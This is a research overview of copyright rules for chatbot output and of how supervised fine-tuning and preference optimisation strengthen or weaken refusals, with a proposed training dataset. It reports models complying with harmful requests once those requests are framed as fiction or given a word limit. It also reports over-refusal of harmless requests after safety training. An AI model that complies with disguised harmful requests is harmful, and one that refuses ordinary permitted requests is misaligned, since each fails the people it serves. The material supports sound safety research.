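The ruling is not final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to MME (2026). Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reports OpenAI's main objection, that models learn statistical patterns and do not store copies that anyone can simply call up. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI und Urheberrechte* reports that the OpenAI case still had no final decision on 31 July 2026, when the same chamber ruled for GEMA against Suno, an AI music generator.

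Suno argued that it was not responsible for outputs that a user had deliberately prompted. DATEV's *Urteil-GEMA-gegen-SUNO* explains that GEMA's prompts supplied the original lyrics, the title and a musical style, but nothing about melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. The court still upheld GEMA's claims over the outputs. That ruling is not final either, and because the same chamber decided both cases, it adds little independent support to the first.

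Other courts may disagree about memorisation. In a 2025 case brought by Getty Images, a British court found that the model did not store its training data, Rhein-Zeitung reports. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Munich judges pointed to a pending Hungarian case at the EU's Court of Justice, C-250/25, which should clarify how to interpret the law. However, the British finding concerns what a model contains and does not make it lawful for a chatbot to recite a song.

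The best-known American rulings of 2025 also don't decide whether a model that recites a book infringes copyright. In June, two federal judges in California ruled that Anthropic's and Meta's use of books to train their models was fair use. The authors suing Anthropic did not claim that its models had given users copies of their books, and Anthropic's later $1.5 billion settlement concerned pirated copies that it had downloaded. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge found that Llama would not reproduce more than about 50 words of any plaintiff's book, a finding that would not help a developer whose model can recite most of a book.

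### What the EU's code asks of open developers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy, and the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives them one way to show that they comply. Under its copyright chapter (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025), developers who sign must put "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" in place to stop their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing manner. They must also prohibit infringing uses in their terms.

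Under the second commitment, developers of models released under free and open-source licences only have to alert users, in the documentation, that infringing uses are prohibited. Communia (2025), an association that defends the public domain, counts this exception among the code's improvements for open-source AI. The exception does not cover the technical safeguards, which apply whether a developer runs the model in its own product or supplies it to others.

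An earlier draft placed more responsibility on deployers by encouraging developers to supply a model only to companies that promised to prevent repeated output "identical or recognisably similar to protected works" (Communia, 2024). Several model developers and civil society groups objected that the Act's copyright duty applies only to model providers and not to downstream systems. The final chapter has no such condition, so a signatory cannot meet its commitment just by passing the duty on in a contract.

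The code therefore gives the third view only limited support, but it does not require blanket refusal. It does not specify which safeguards are enough, so refusal training could count, as could removing repeated copies of a book from the pretraining data. It also makes allowance for small companies. The commitment covers only infringing copies of training content, so it does not apply to lawful quotation or to a poem that the user pastes in. Signing the code does not establish that a company complies with copyright law, which is for the courts to decide.

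### What OpenAI's rules say about lyrics and supplied text

The Model Spec is most specific about lyrics. When a user asks for the lyrics of a song that is not in the public domain, the model should decline to give them in full and offer to analyse the song's themes. When a user links to a paywalled news article, the model should decline to bypass the paywall and ask what the user wants to know. The rule has no example about a book or a short quotation.

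OpenAI published a revised Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The changes described in Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) do not concern the rule on creators. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions and judged them similar in practice. The rule has therefore probably survived, though its wording may have changed.

Another rule in the 2025 version lets the model translate, paraphrase or summarise text the user supplies, even if the model would otherwise have to withhold the result. OpenAI reasons that transforming a text adds little risk when the user already has it, and tells the model to assume the user has the right to provide it. The rule covers "restricted or sensitive content", and its examples involve drugs and personal data. It seems to cover copyrighted text also, because the rule on creators appears under restricted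 content.

### Labels for copyright requests

The code and the Model Spec both treat text that comes from the model differently from text the user provides. Writers of training examples can use the same distinction. The labels below are a proposal based on these sources, not legal advice.

| Request | Suggested label | Do the sources agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Full protected text or a long extract, from memory or from a page the model looks up | Decline the text and offer a summary or discussion | Mostly, but some would leave the duty to the deployer or user |
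| Short quotation | Answer, using a line or two to support a point | No. European law sets no safe length, and OpenAI's example mentions only full lyrics |
| Summary | Answer in new words | Yes, unless the summary closely follows the original's wording |
| Translation of text the user supplies | Answer | No. OpenAI's rule seems to allow it, but some copyright benchmarks count it against a model |
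| Parody or imitation of a style | Answer with new text | Partly. Style is free to imitate, but the European exception for pastiche is unsettled |
| Public-domain text | Answer in full | Yes, but the length of protection varies by country |
| Text of unknown status | Treat a long extract as protected and answer other requests | Neither the code nor the Model Spec gives a specific rule |

Short quotations are the hardest to label. Mueller and colleagues explain that EU law has no exemption for trivial amounts, so even a brief extract from a novel can be protected if it is original enough. The exception for quotations applies only when the quoted words serve a purpose within a new text, such as illustrating a claim, so quotation marks alone are not enough. Quoting is therefore safer when a user asks how a novel's opening line sets the tone than when a user asks for its ten best lines.

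The 160-character threshold that Mueller and colleagues used comes from a German law on material that users upload to online platforms. Under certain conditions, the law presumes extracts up to this length are lawful. In English, 160 characters is about 27 words, which is a reasonable upper limit for quotations in training examples, but the law was not written for chatbots and gives their developers no guarantee. A request for a whole chorus belongs in the first row, since it was one of the prompts in the Munich case. HarmBench's copyright check would miss most recited choruses, so a model could score well on it and still break this rule.

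Copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea, not the idea itself, so summaries and imitations of style are usually fine. But changing a few words does not make a copy lawful if the original's distinctive character remains. A parody that repeats most of a song with a new chorus is riskier than one that borrows only its theme.

Copyright in the EU lasts until 70 years after the author's death, so in 2026 the works of writers who died in 1955 or earlier are free to reproduce, although a recent translation may have its own copyright. Models sometimes cite copyright when they refuse to repeat public-domain text, so it is worth including training examples that answer requests for it in full.

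When a work's copyright status is unknown, the user loses relatively little if the model declines to reproduce a long extract but still offers a summary. The reply should state that the status is uncertain, not that the work is protected. OpenAI tells its models to assume good intentions when a user's aim is unclear, but that guidance doesn't address uncertainty about the work itself.

The model should not avoid copying lyrics by inventing some and presenting them as real. Taylor Wessing reports that the Munich court dismissed GEMA's additional claim that attributing altered lyrics to songwriters violated their personality rights. Invented lyrics may therefore carry less legal risk than accurate ones, but they still mislead the user.

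Some requests combine text the user supplies with text the model has memorised. A user might paste the first verse of a song and ask for the rest, or paste a garbled version and ask the model to correct it. The model would have to provide protected words that the user did not have, even though both requests look like work on supplied text. OpenAI says that a model transforming restricted content should not create or infer the missing parts, so these requests belong in the first row too. A user's requests for a song one line at a time also belong there. Each reply would pass as a short quotation, so the person labelling the examples has to read the whole conversation.

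## Teaching refusals by supervised fine-tuning

SFT is the most direct way to teach a model which requests to refuse, and it works well for ordinary harmful requests. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that the pretrained version of Olmo 3 7B gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the prompts in SORRY-Bench, a refusal test, and that the Instruct version did so for 3.0% after SFT. The same method could work for copyright requests and requests that include a passage, but open datasets seem to contain few examples of either.

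### How an example changes the model

Let x be the prompt, including any passage the user supplies, and let y₁ … y_N be the tokens of the example response. SFT adjusts the model's parameters to reduce this loss:

L = −[ln P(y₁ | x) + ln P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + ln P(y_N | x, y₁ … y_{N−1})]

Each term of the loss is larger when the model gives the example's next token a lower probability. Suppose the example is a refusal and the model gives its first token a probability of only 5%. That token adds 3.0 to the loss, about as much as 28 later tokens with a probability of 90%, which add about 0.1 each. When a model would otherwise comply, much of the training update therefore goes toward changing the first few words of its reply.

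The loss covers only the response, so a model that learns to refuse a request with a chemistry paper attached isn't trained to write the paper. The loss also has no term that penalizes bad replies. Training makes the refusal more likely, and compliance becomes less likely only because the probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1.

Developers must also choose how to weight examples of different lengths. Averaging the loss within each response first gives every example equal weight, while summing the loss over all tokens gives every token equal weight. Lambert and colleagues weighted tokens equally for Tülu 3 because it generally gave better results. A 40-token refusal then has a tenth of the weight of a 400-token answer, so refusals can have less influence than their share of the dataset suggests.

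### How developers make the examples

Building the training data usually starts with a list of harms. For WildGuardMix, the dataset behind the WildGuard classifier, Rao and colleagues defined 13 kinds of harm and listed narrower topics under each by hand. They gave GPT-4 one topic at a time, had it write three specific, realistic requests, and removed near-duplicates.

They then sent the requests to several language models, adding a sentence that told the model to refuse or to comply. GPT-4 checked whether each response followed that instruction. In a sample of 500 items, its labels matched the majority view of human annotators 95% of the time for refusals and 82% for harmful responses. A classifier needs examples of both refusal and compliance, but for harmful requests, SFT should use only the refusals.

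Lambert and colleagues kept the WildGuardMix prompts but had GPT-4o write new responses, because weaker models had written the originals. A harmful prompt in the Tülu 3 data may therefore not be paired with a refusal. If GPT-4o answered a request for song lyrics and no later filter removed the answer, Tülu 3 was trained to answer it too.

Developers also need harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. Rao and colleagues had GPT-4 write requests that sound alarming but are safe. In one copyright example, a user asks whether they may write a sequel to a favourite book for a creative writing class.

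*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) shows how much a harmless prompt's resemblance to a harmful one can affect refusals. It introduces WildJailbreak, a dataset of about 262,000 prompts and responses. The dataset includes harmful and harmless prompts, both in plain form and rewritten to look like jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into complying). A 7-billion-parameter model trained on all four types refused 1.6% of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. When trained without the harmless examples, it refused 54.4% of them, while its refusals of plain harmless prompts rose only from 8.8% to 10.0%. A model could similarly learn to refuse harmless requests that include a chemistry paper if every training example with such a paper attached ends in a refusal.

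Lambert and colleagues then filtered the training data for overlap with the test prompts. They removed a training example if its prompt shared eight-token sequences covering more than half of a test prompt's tokens. This removed 1.1% of WildGuardMix and 0.7% of WildJailbreak. Without this step, a good safety score could partly reflect memorized test prompts.

Finally, developers mix the safety examples with general data, which can also teach unsafe behavior. When Lambert and colleagues left out WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with GPT-4, Tülu 3's safety average rose from 93.1 to 95.2, but its score on a test of chat quality fell from 12.4 to 7.5. *WildTeaming* found that an older Tülu mix contained responses that refused and then complied anyway. It removed every response with a refusal phrase and added 200,000 WildJailbreak examples to the remaining 300,000 general ones.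 The share of harmful replies on HarmBench fell from 59.1% without refusal training to 3.1% with the new mix. These percentages match 94 and 5 of the 159 standard requests, so the result doesn't measure responses to contextual or copyright requests.

### What the open refusal datasets cover

Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 both use prompts from WildGuardMix, WildJailbreak and CoCoNot. CoCoNot is a set of requests that a model should not simply carry out. Ettinger and colleagues filtered all three sets further for Olmo 3 Think.

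| Dataset | Prompts in Tülu 3 SFT | Prompts in Olmo 3 Think SFT |
|---|---|---|
| CoCoNot | 10,983 | 10,227 |
| WildGuardMix | 50,000 | 38,315 |
| WildJailbreak | 50,000 | 41,100 |

Many of these prompts do not concern harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts 6,526 CoCoNot prompts by the reason for not complying, and only 2,596 (40%) raise safety concerns. The others treat the model as a person, leave out necessary information, ask for something it cannot do, or have no definite answer. WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak were each designed to be about half harmless.

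The number of copyright prompts in Olmo 3's data can only be estimated. WildGuardMix has 1,771 copyright prompts, which make up 2.4% of its 75,360 synthetic training items. If Ettinger and colleagues' selection from it has the same proportion, it contains about 900. WildJailbreak also covers 13 kinds of harm but has no published count for each. If copyright makes up the same share of its harmful prompts as in WildGuardMix (about 4%), Olmo 3's selection from it contains another 850 or so. The total would be about 1,750 prompts, or one in every 1,300 SFT examples. CoCoNot may add some, since its published categories do not separate copyright from other safety concerns.

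Even fewer of these prompts are likely to be requests for protected text. A copyright violation can also mean pirating a film or selling copied designs. One of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts is a question about where to download copyright-free ebooks. Training a model to refuse to help with piracy may not teach it to refuse a request for lyrics.

Supplied passages are probably rarer still. Rao and colleagues told GPT-4 to put each harmful request on a single line, which leaves no room for a long document. The jailbreak versions are longer, and one WildJailbreak example includes an empty table for the model to fill in, but the extra text mostly disguises the request and seldom gives the model a source to work from. So probably almost no plain harmful requests include a real passage, though a few taken from real conversations may.

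By contrast, the Tülu 3 SFT data include 10,000 tasks on scientific literature and 5,000 on tables, which normally come with supplied material and a response that completes the task. This supports the idea that missing examples cause some of the contextual failures, but only an experiment that adds the examples could confirm it.

### One set of rules in four wordings

Zhang fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B on only 130 examples: 70 harmful requests, 30 jailbreaks and 30 ordinary questions, such as which drinks are healthiest. To test whether the wording of the safety rules matters, Zhang had another language model write the responses while following one of several versions of the same twelve rules.

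One version lists the rules plainly. Another presents them as the commandments of an invented faith with its own saint. A third uses the same religious refusals but replaces 20 of the ordinary questions with ones that the model answers by describing its identity and beliefs. The last version drops the religion and states the rules as first-person commitments beginning "I will not". Its refusals tend to be shorter and more direct.

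Zhang trained the models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters fixed and learns a small correction to them:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

W is one of the model's original matrices, and B and A are two thin matrices that training adjusts. With a rank r of 16, the correction to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 131,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the original. Zhang also set α to 16, so the correction is added to W without scaling. Training ran for 100 steps of eight examples each, so it used each example about six times.

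The next table gives the percentage of HarmBench requests each model refused.

| Model and request type | Before training | Plain rules | Creed | Creed with identity | Commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, contextual | 46.9 | 61.7 | 67.9 | 60.5 | 85.2 |
| Qwen, contextual | 45.7 | 43.2 | 46.9 | 44.4 | 56.8 |
| Gemma, contextual | 37.0 | 39.5 | 50.6 | 45.7 | 90.1 |
| Llama, copyright | 10.0 | 15.0 | 16.2 | 13.8 | 16.2 |
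| Qwen, copyright | 10.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 21.2 | 52.5 |
| Gemma, copyright | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.5 |

The commitments worked best overall for every model. They raised contextual refusals by 38.3 percentage points on Llama, 11.1 on Qwen and 53.1 on Gemma, and copyright refusals by 42.5 points on Qwen. Qwen's contextual gain was only nine requests and could partly be chance, but the gains on Llama and Gemma are far too large for chance to explain. When Zhang repeated two of the Llama runs with different random seeds, the overall refusal rates were 75.3% and 75.9% for the commitments, and 67.1% and 68.3% for the creed.

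It is less clear which feature of the commitments helped, because they differ from the plain rules in several ways at once, including their use of the first person, their stated reasons and the directness of their refusals. Zhang therefore claims only that the gains do not require religious or identity language.

Llama and Gemma became much better at refusing requests that come with a passage, even though Zhang's printed training prompts are short and include no documents. This complicates the explanation that models answer such requests because their training lacked similar examples. Learning to refuse ordinary harmful requests can evidently carry over to contextual ones, at least when a model already refuses most ordinary ones. The suspicious wording of many contextual instructions in HarmBench probably makes this easier.

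After training on the same 130 examples, Qwen refused 42 of the 80 copyright requests, up from 8, while Llama went from 8 to 13. The increase is also surprising because the rules forbid help with illegal acts, but none of them mentions copyright. Zhang suggests that the commitments made the models more inclined to refuse in general, which would be a problem if Qwen now also refuses to recite public-domain poems.

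Gemma's copyright gain is partly a counting error. In some of the 18 replies counted as refusals, Gemma asked the user for the passage or more context instead of declining to reproduce the text. These replies suggest that Gemma would comply if the user sent more information. Zhang describes them as a small subset but doesn't give the number, so 22.5% is an upper limit on Gemma's copyright refusal rate. Even if all 18 were miscounted, Gemma's overall refusal rate would be 71.3%, still well above the 57.5% for the next-best wording.

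Scores on two knowledge tests, MMLU and ARC-Challenge, do not rule out over-refusal, although Zhang argues that they do. Both tests are multiple choice, and the usual scoring method compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed answers, so a model that refused every request for a summary could still get a perfect score. Within each model, scores for the four wordings differed by at most 0.24 points on MMLU and 0.94 on ARC. This comparison leaves out the original models, so it does not show whether the fine-tuning itself reduced the models' knowledge.

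### Training on HarmBench's development requests

In *Before Retrieval Begins* (October 2026), Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy fine-tuned seven open-weight models on 80 harmful requests from HarmBench's development set and 80 harmless instructions. They paired each harmful request with one of eight short refusals and each harmless instruction with an answer from GPT-4o. The development set's 80 text requests include 19 contextual and 20 copyright requests, so about half of the training refusals should address these two gaps, a far higher share than in the large open datasets.

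Nawal and colleagues tested whether learning to refuse in writing also stops a model from fetching a web page that would help with a harmful request. They used 296 other HarmBench requests, each with the address of a relevant page. They also gave the models the harmless task of summarising the same pages.

| Model | Fetched page for harmful request, before | After | Fetched page for harmless summary, after |
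|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 89.9% | 28.4% | 95.9% |
| Hermes 3 8B | 84.5% | 29.7% | 94.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.3% | 50.7% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.2% | 28.0% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.6% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Before training, every model fetched the page for at least 95% of the harmless summaries. After training, three models kept most of that ability and made far fewer harmful calls. The recipe failed on three others, because Granite and Mistral 7B stopped fetching pages altogether and Qwen repeated the tokens that start a tool call.

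None of the training examples, including the 80 harmless ones, contained a tool call. This may be why the harmless examples did not preserve the models' ability to fetch a page when that is the right thing to do. The learning rate, which was ten times Zhang's, may also have contributed. Each model had only one run, so some of the failures may be due to chance.

The results don't include refusal rates for contextual or copyright requests, so this experiment and Zhang's can't show which training data work better for those requests. Scoring the same fine-tuned models on HarmBench's test set, by request type, would be an easy way to find out.

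### Templates with harmful and harmless versions

Another October experiment, *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026), used far more data and generated harmless prompts along with harmful ones. It started with 2,500 harmful prompts from WildGuardMix. A language model replaced the words that made each prompt harmful with a labelled slot, such as one for an illegal substance. It translated the template into other languages and filled the slot with either harmful or harmless terms. The harmful and harmless versions share almost all their wording, so a model cannot tell them apart by sentence pattern.

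The training data cover 44 languages and contain about 208,000 harmful examples, 201,000 harmless ones and 1.85 million general ones. The harmless set includes 25,000 short requests that begin with words such as "Write" or "Explain". Neuwinger and colleagues added them because almost all the other short task requests in the safety data had refusals as responses, and a model could have learned to refuse any short request.

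They tested the models on translated HarmBench requests and matched harmless versions. The table gives averages over 60 languages before and after SFT.

| Model | Harmful answers, before | After | Harmless requests refused, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% | 3.0% | 10.3% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% | 1.7% | 4.5% | 14.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% | 4.3% | 2.7% | 28.4% |

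Harmful answers fell sharply in every model, but Olmo 3 also began refusing more than a quarter of the harmless requests. Matched examples are therefore not enough to prevent over-refusal. The true increase in over-refusal may be smaller, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the harmless labels they checked. In a separate check on Apertus and Llama, most of the additional refusals were partial or hedged.

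Nearly all of Olmo 3's improvement came in languages other than English. In English, its rate of harmful answers was 1.3% before SFT and 1.5% after, and it refused 10.3% of harmless requests both times. SFT also lowered Llama's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 84.0 to 67.9. Neuwinger and colleagues think this drop may reflect the quality of their general data.

They left out HarmBench's contextual and copyright requests because the harm depends on information outside the prompt's wording, so it is hard to isolate in a slot. The idea can still be adapted by using the supplied passage as the slot for a contextual request and the title of the work for a copyright request.

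### A small dataset for both gaps

The following design applies that idea by grouping examples into families of four, each with one request to refuse and three similar requests to answer.

| Family | Material | Request | Example response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual | Paper on a hazardous procedure | Turn the method into steps for a beginner | Decline and offer a general explanation |
| Contextual | The same paper | Explain to general readers why the law restricts this work | Answer |
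| Contextual | Paper on a harmless procedure | Turn the method into steps for a beginner | Answer |
| Contextual | The same harmless paper | Explain to general readers why the work matters | Answer |
| Copyright | Title of a protected song or book | Give the full text | Decline and offer a summary |
| Copyright | The same title | Describe the themes | Answer in new words |
| Copyright | Title of a public-domain work | Give the full text | Answer in full |
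| Copyright | Protected passage the user supplies | Translate it | Answer |

In a contextual family, a model must use both the paper and the instruction to identify the request to refuse. A model that refuses whenever a paper looks hazardous gets the second example wrong, and one that refuses every request for beginner's steps gets the third wrong. The copyright families use the labels proposed earlier for lyrics, summaries, translations and public-domain works.

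Developers should remove the operational details from the hazardous papers. The model can still learn to refuse without them, because SFT does not train it to reproduce the prompt. Removing them also makes the dataset safer to share. The harmless papers need similar cuts, or the model might learn to refuse any paper with gaps in it. For public-domain works, someone should check each response against a reliable copy. Short, famous poems are the best choice, because training a model to recite a text it has never memorised could encourage it to make up the words.

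A developer could write 200 families of each kind and use half for training. That gives 800 training examples, including 200 refusals. Adding 200 refusals of ordinary harmful requests and 3,000 general examples brings the total to 4,000. If refusals average 60 tokens and other responses average 300, refusals make up 10% of the examples but only about 2% of the response tokens. A developer who weights every token equally may therefore need to repeat the refusals.

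The other 200 families form the held-out test. Neuwinger and colleagues kept every version of a prompt on the same side of the split, and the same rule should apply here, so that no song or paper appears in both training and testing. Reserving some kinds of material for the test, such as film scripts and one field of biology, would also show whether the model had learned more than a list of familiar cases.

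A family should count as correct only if the model handles all four requests properly. A model that refuses everything or answers everything then scores zero. With 100 test families of each kind, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points, which is small enough to detect gains as large as Llama's in Zhang's experiment but not a gain of five points.

The design also needs a comparison run, because Zhang's results show that training on general refusals alone can increase refusals of contextual requests. This run would use the same number of refusals, the same response style and the same general data, but its harmful requests would all be ordinary ones. Any difference between the two runs would come from the new families, including their harmless examples. Developers can choose settings with HarmBench's development requests and save its test requests for a single final check.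 For copyright, they should record both whether the model declined and whether protected text appeared, since a model can decline and still reproduce the text in the same reply.

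## How preference optimisation strengthens or weakens refusals

Preference optimisation shows a model a reply to avoid as well as one to give, whereas SFT shows only the reply to give. It can therefore push a model directly away from reciting lyrics or explaining a hazardous procedure, but it can just as easily push a model away from refusing. The public records of Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 contain examples of both.

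### The DPO loss and one worked pair

For a prompt x with a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, DPO adjusts the model to reduce this loss:

L = −ln σ(β[ln(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − ln(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x))])

π is the probability that the model in training gives a response, and π_ref is the probability that a frozen copy from before DPO gives it. Each logarithm therefore measures how much more or less likely a response has become since DPO began. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how far the probabilities must move before the loss gets small.

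Suppose β is 0.1, the preferred response has a log-ratio of +2, and the rejected one has a log-ratio of −3. The preferred response is now about 7 times as likely as it was before training, and the rejected one is about one-twentieth as likely. The margin, the number inside σ, is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is about 0.622, the loss is −ln 0.622, or about 0.474. Before training, both log-ratios were 0, so the loss was about 0.693.

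If the preferred response declines to turn a dangerous paper into steps for a beginner and the rejected one writes the steps, this update trains the model to refuse. Swapping the labels trains it to comply, because the formula has no term for harm. The swap changes the margin from 0.5 to −0.5 and raises the loss to 0.974. The strength of the update is proportional to 1 − σ(margin), so it rises from 0.38 to 0.62. A mislabelled pair therefore has the strongest effect on a model that has already learned to refuse.

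The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Values of −1 for the preferred response and −6 for the rejected one give the same loss, 0.474, as +2 and −3, although in the first case both responses have become less likely. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) found in *Suan* that the preferred responses became much less likely when they trained a Gemma 2 model with DPO. If the preferred response is a refusal, the model may end up giving a reply that neither example shows, such as a different refusal or a hedged answer.

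### How developers choose the preferred response

The Olmo 2 preference data contain 378,341 pairs. Xiao and Aranguri (2026) explain in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* that the developers collected answers from a pool of 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them against a rubric. As with Tülu 3, the top-rated answer became the preferred response and a random lower-rated one the rejected response.

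Lambert and colleagues' rubric for Tülu 3 covered helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, but not harmlessness. A judge applying such a rubric may score compliance with a harmful request above a refusal, because a refusal can be honest but does not follow the instruction.

Taking the highest-scoring of several answers as the preferred response makes this worse. Suppose four models answer a harmful prompt and each has a 10% chance of complying. At least one will comply 34% of the time, and if the judge always scores compliance above refusal, the preferred response will be compliant in all of those cases.

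Olmo 3 Instruct uses a newer set called Dolci, which has 259,922 pairs. It consists of pairs built by a rule called delta learning, pairs chosen by a judge model, and 10,000 pairs from longer conversations (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026, *Anatomy of Post-Training*). Delta learning takes the preferred response from a stronger model and the rejected one from a much weaker model, on the assumption that the stronger model usually writes the better answer.

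Treating the stronger model's response as the better one is reasonable for mathematics or essay writing. For a harmful request, what the pair teaches depends on how the two source models tend to respond. If the stronger model complies with a request framed as fiction and the weaker one gives a stock refusal, the pair teaches compliance. The pair teaches refusal when the stronger model refuses despite the framing and the weaker one complies.

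### Olmo 3 from stage to stage

Ettinger and colleagues published scores on two safety tests for Olmo 3 7B Instruct after each stage of post-training. One of the tests, WildJailbreak, consists of harmful requests disguised, for example, as a story or a role-play. On both tests, a higher score means a safer model.

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 87.7% | 94.3% | 94.9% |
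| WildJailbreak, harmful prompts refused | 80.9% | 72.5% | 69.1% |

DPO cut HarmBench failures from about 39 of 320 requests to about 18, but it also made the model refuse fewer disguised requests. Reinforcement learning then had smaller effects in the same directions.

One likely reason is that the two tests contain different kinds of request. A preference dataset can mark refusal as the better response to a plainly harmful request, but compliance as the better response to a similar request presented as fiction. DPO on such data would strengthen refusals of the plain requests in HarmBench and weaken refusals of the disguised ones in WildJailbreak.

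The scoring also differs. Ettinger and colleagues counted a HarmBench reply as a failure only if WildGuard labelled it harmful, while the WildJailbreak score counts refusals. A model that gives bland general advice instead of refusing disguised requests would lose points on WildJailbreak without doing any harm. Some of the fall from 80.9% to 69.1% may therefore come from harmless replies.

It is unclear how much of the HarmBench improvement was on copyright or contextual requests. The totals show only that the model passed at least half of each kind after SFT and at least three-quarters after DPO, so the pass rate for either kind could have stayed the same throughout.

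### Tracing compliance to pairs in Dolci

Bhalla and colleagues wanted to predict, before any training, what a preference dataset would teach a model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They grouped related features and compared how often each group was active in the preferred and rejected responses.

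They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci and checked their predictions. Across feature groups, the predicted changes accounted for about 90% of the variation in the observed changes (R² = 0.9). Predictions for particular kinds of prompt were less accurate (R² = 0.58).

In some of the pairs analysed, the preferred response complied with an unsafe request. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026), which built Dolci, accepts this finding. It says that preference training improved Olmo's general abilities but also made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, for example when they were part of a story or a hypothetical scenario.

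To find such pairs automatically, Bhalla and colleagues computed a refusal direction, the difference between a model's average internal activity on harmful prompts and on benign ones. They scored each response by how strongly the model's activity pointed in that direction while processing it. A pair is suspect if the rejected response scores much higher than the preferred one, because the rejected response is then probably a refusal and the preferred one probably complies.

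The simplest repair was to drop the 5% of pairs with the largest gap, about 13,000 pairs in Dolci. Another repair, reward shaping, keeps every pair and adds a term to the DPO margin:

margin = β(log-ratio of y⁺ − log-ratio of y⁻) + λ(s⁺ − s⁻)

Here s⁺ and s⁻ are the standardised refusal scores of the preferred and rejected responses, and λ is negative. The worked pair has a margin of 0.5. With λ at −2, if the preferred response scores 1 point lower on refusal than the rejected one, the margin rises to 2.5 and the pull on the model falls from 0.38 to 0.08. If it scores 1 point higher, the margin drops to −1.5 and the pull rises to 0.82. The model therefore learns much more from pairs where the preferred response refuses than from pairs where it complies.

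The table gives the average rate of harmful replies across several safety tests. The Tülu model used its own preference data, and the other three used Dolci.

| Model | SFT | Ordinary DPO | DPO without the worst 5% of pairs | DPO with reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% | 4.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 3.4% |
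| Tülu 3 70B | 7.4% | 19.7% | 5.0% | 0.3% |

Ordinary DPO made every model less safe. Safety fell most in the model that wasn't trained on Dolci, so the problem is not limited to that dataset. Removing the suspect pairs and reward shaping both kept most or all of DPO's benefit to general ability. For Olmo 3 7B, average accuracy on 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks rose from 54.1% to 62.9% with ordinary DPO, to 63.3% with the suspect pairs removed, and to 64.0% with reward shaping.

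The results for the two smaller models are probably slightly too favourable, because Bhalla and colleagues tried several settings and report the best one. Reward shaping also made the models refuse more harmless requests. A third repair, which altered the model's internal activity during training, was less reliable. On Tülu 3 70B, one version left the harmful rate at 17.9% and another cut it to 8.8%.

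General refusal was easier to repair than narrow habits tied to one kind of prompt. When users asked for help with sensitive topics, DPO on Dolci made Llama invent 412 web links in the test, up from 37 after SFT. Removing the 9,732 pairs whose preferred response contained a link only reduced the number to 354. Bhalla and colleagues also filtered the preference pairs to stop the model from writing a peculiar type of crude fan fiction, but this made almost no difference. They found many more examples of it in the SFT data, which may explain why.

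Requests for lyrics are also a narrow kind of prompt, so deleting a few preference pairs may not correct how a model answers them. The refusal direction might also miss the relevant pairs, because the researchers derived it from prompts they labelled harmful, and GPT-oss-20b, at least, has a separate internal feature for refusals on copyright grounds.

### Tracing compliance to pairs in Olmo 2

Xiao and Aranguri found that after DPO, Olmo 2 7B sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. They sampled 100 replies to each of 120 such prompts, and the model complied 7.63% of the time, while the version from before DPO almost never did. Ordinary users often add instructions like these, and a safety test that sends each harmful request on its own would miss the problem.

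To trace the failure, they took 150 prompts that caused it and measured the difference in the model's internal activity between a harmful reply and a harmless one. They averaged these differences to get a direction for the behaviour. For every training pair, they measured the same kind of difference between the preferred and rejected responses, then ranked the pairs by how closely it matched that direction. In many of the top pairs, the request was harmful, the preferred response complied and the rejected response refused.

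They then changed the data and repeated DPO from the SFT version. The table shows the resulting rates of harmful compliance.

| Change to the data | Pairs chosen by the ranking | Pairs chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.63% | 7.63% |
| Remove 3,000 pairs | 5.13% | 6.78% |
| Remove 30,000 pairs | 2.86% | 6.67% |
| Swap labels on 3,000 pairs | 6.38% | 7.68% |
| Swap labels on 30,000 pairs | 1.66% | 4.96% |

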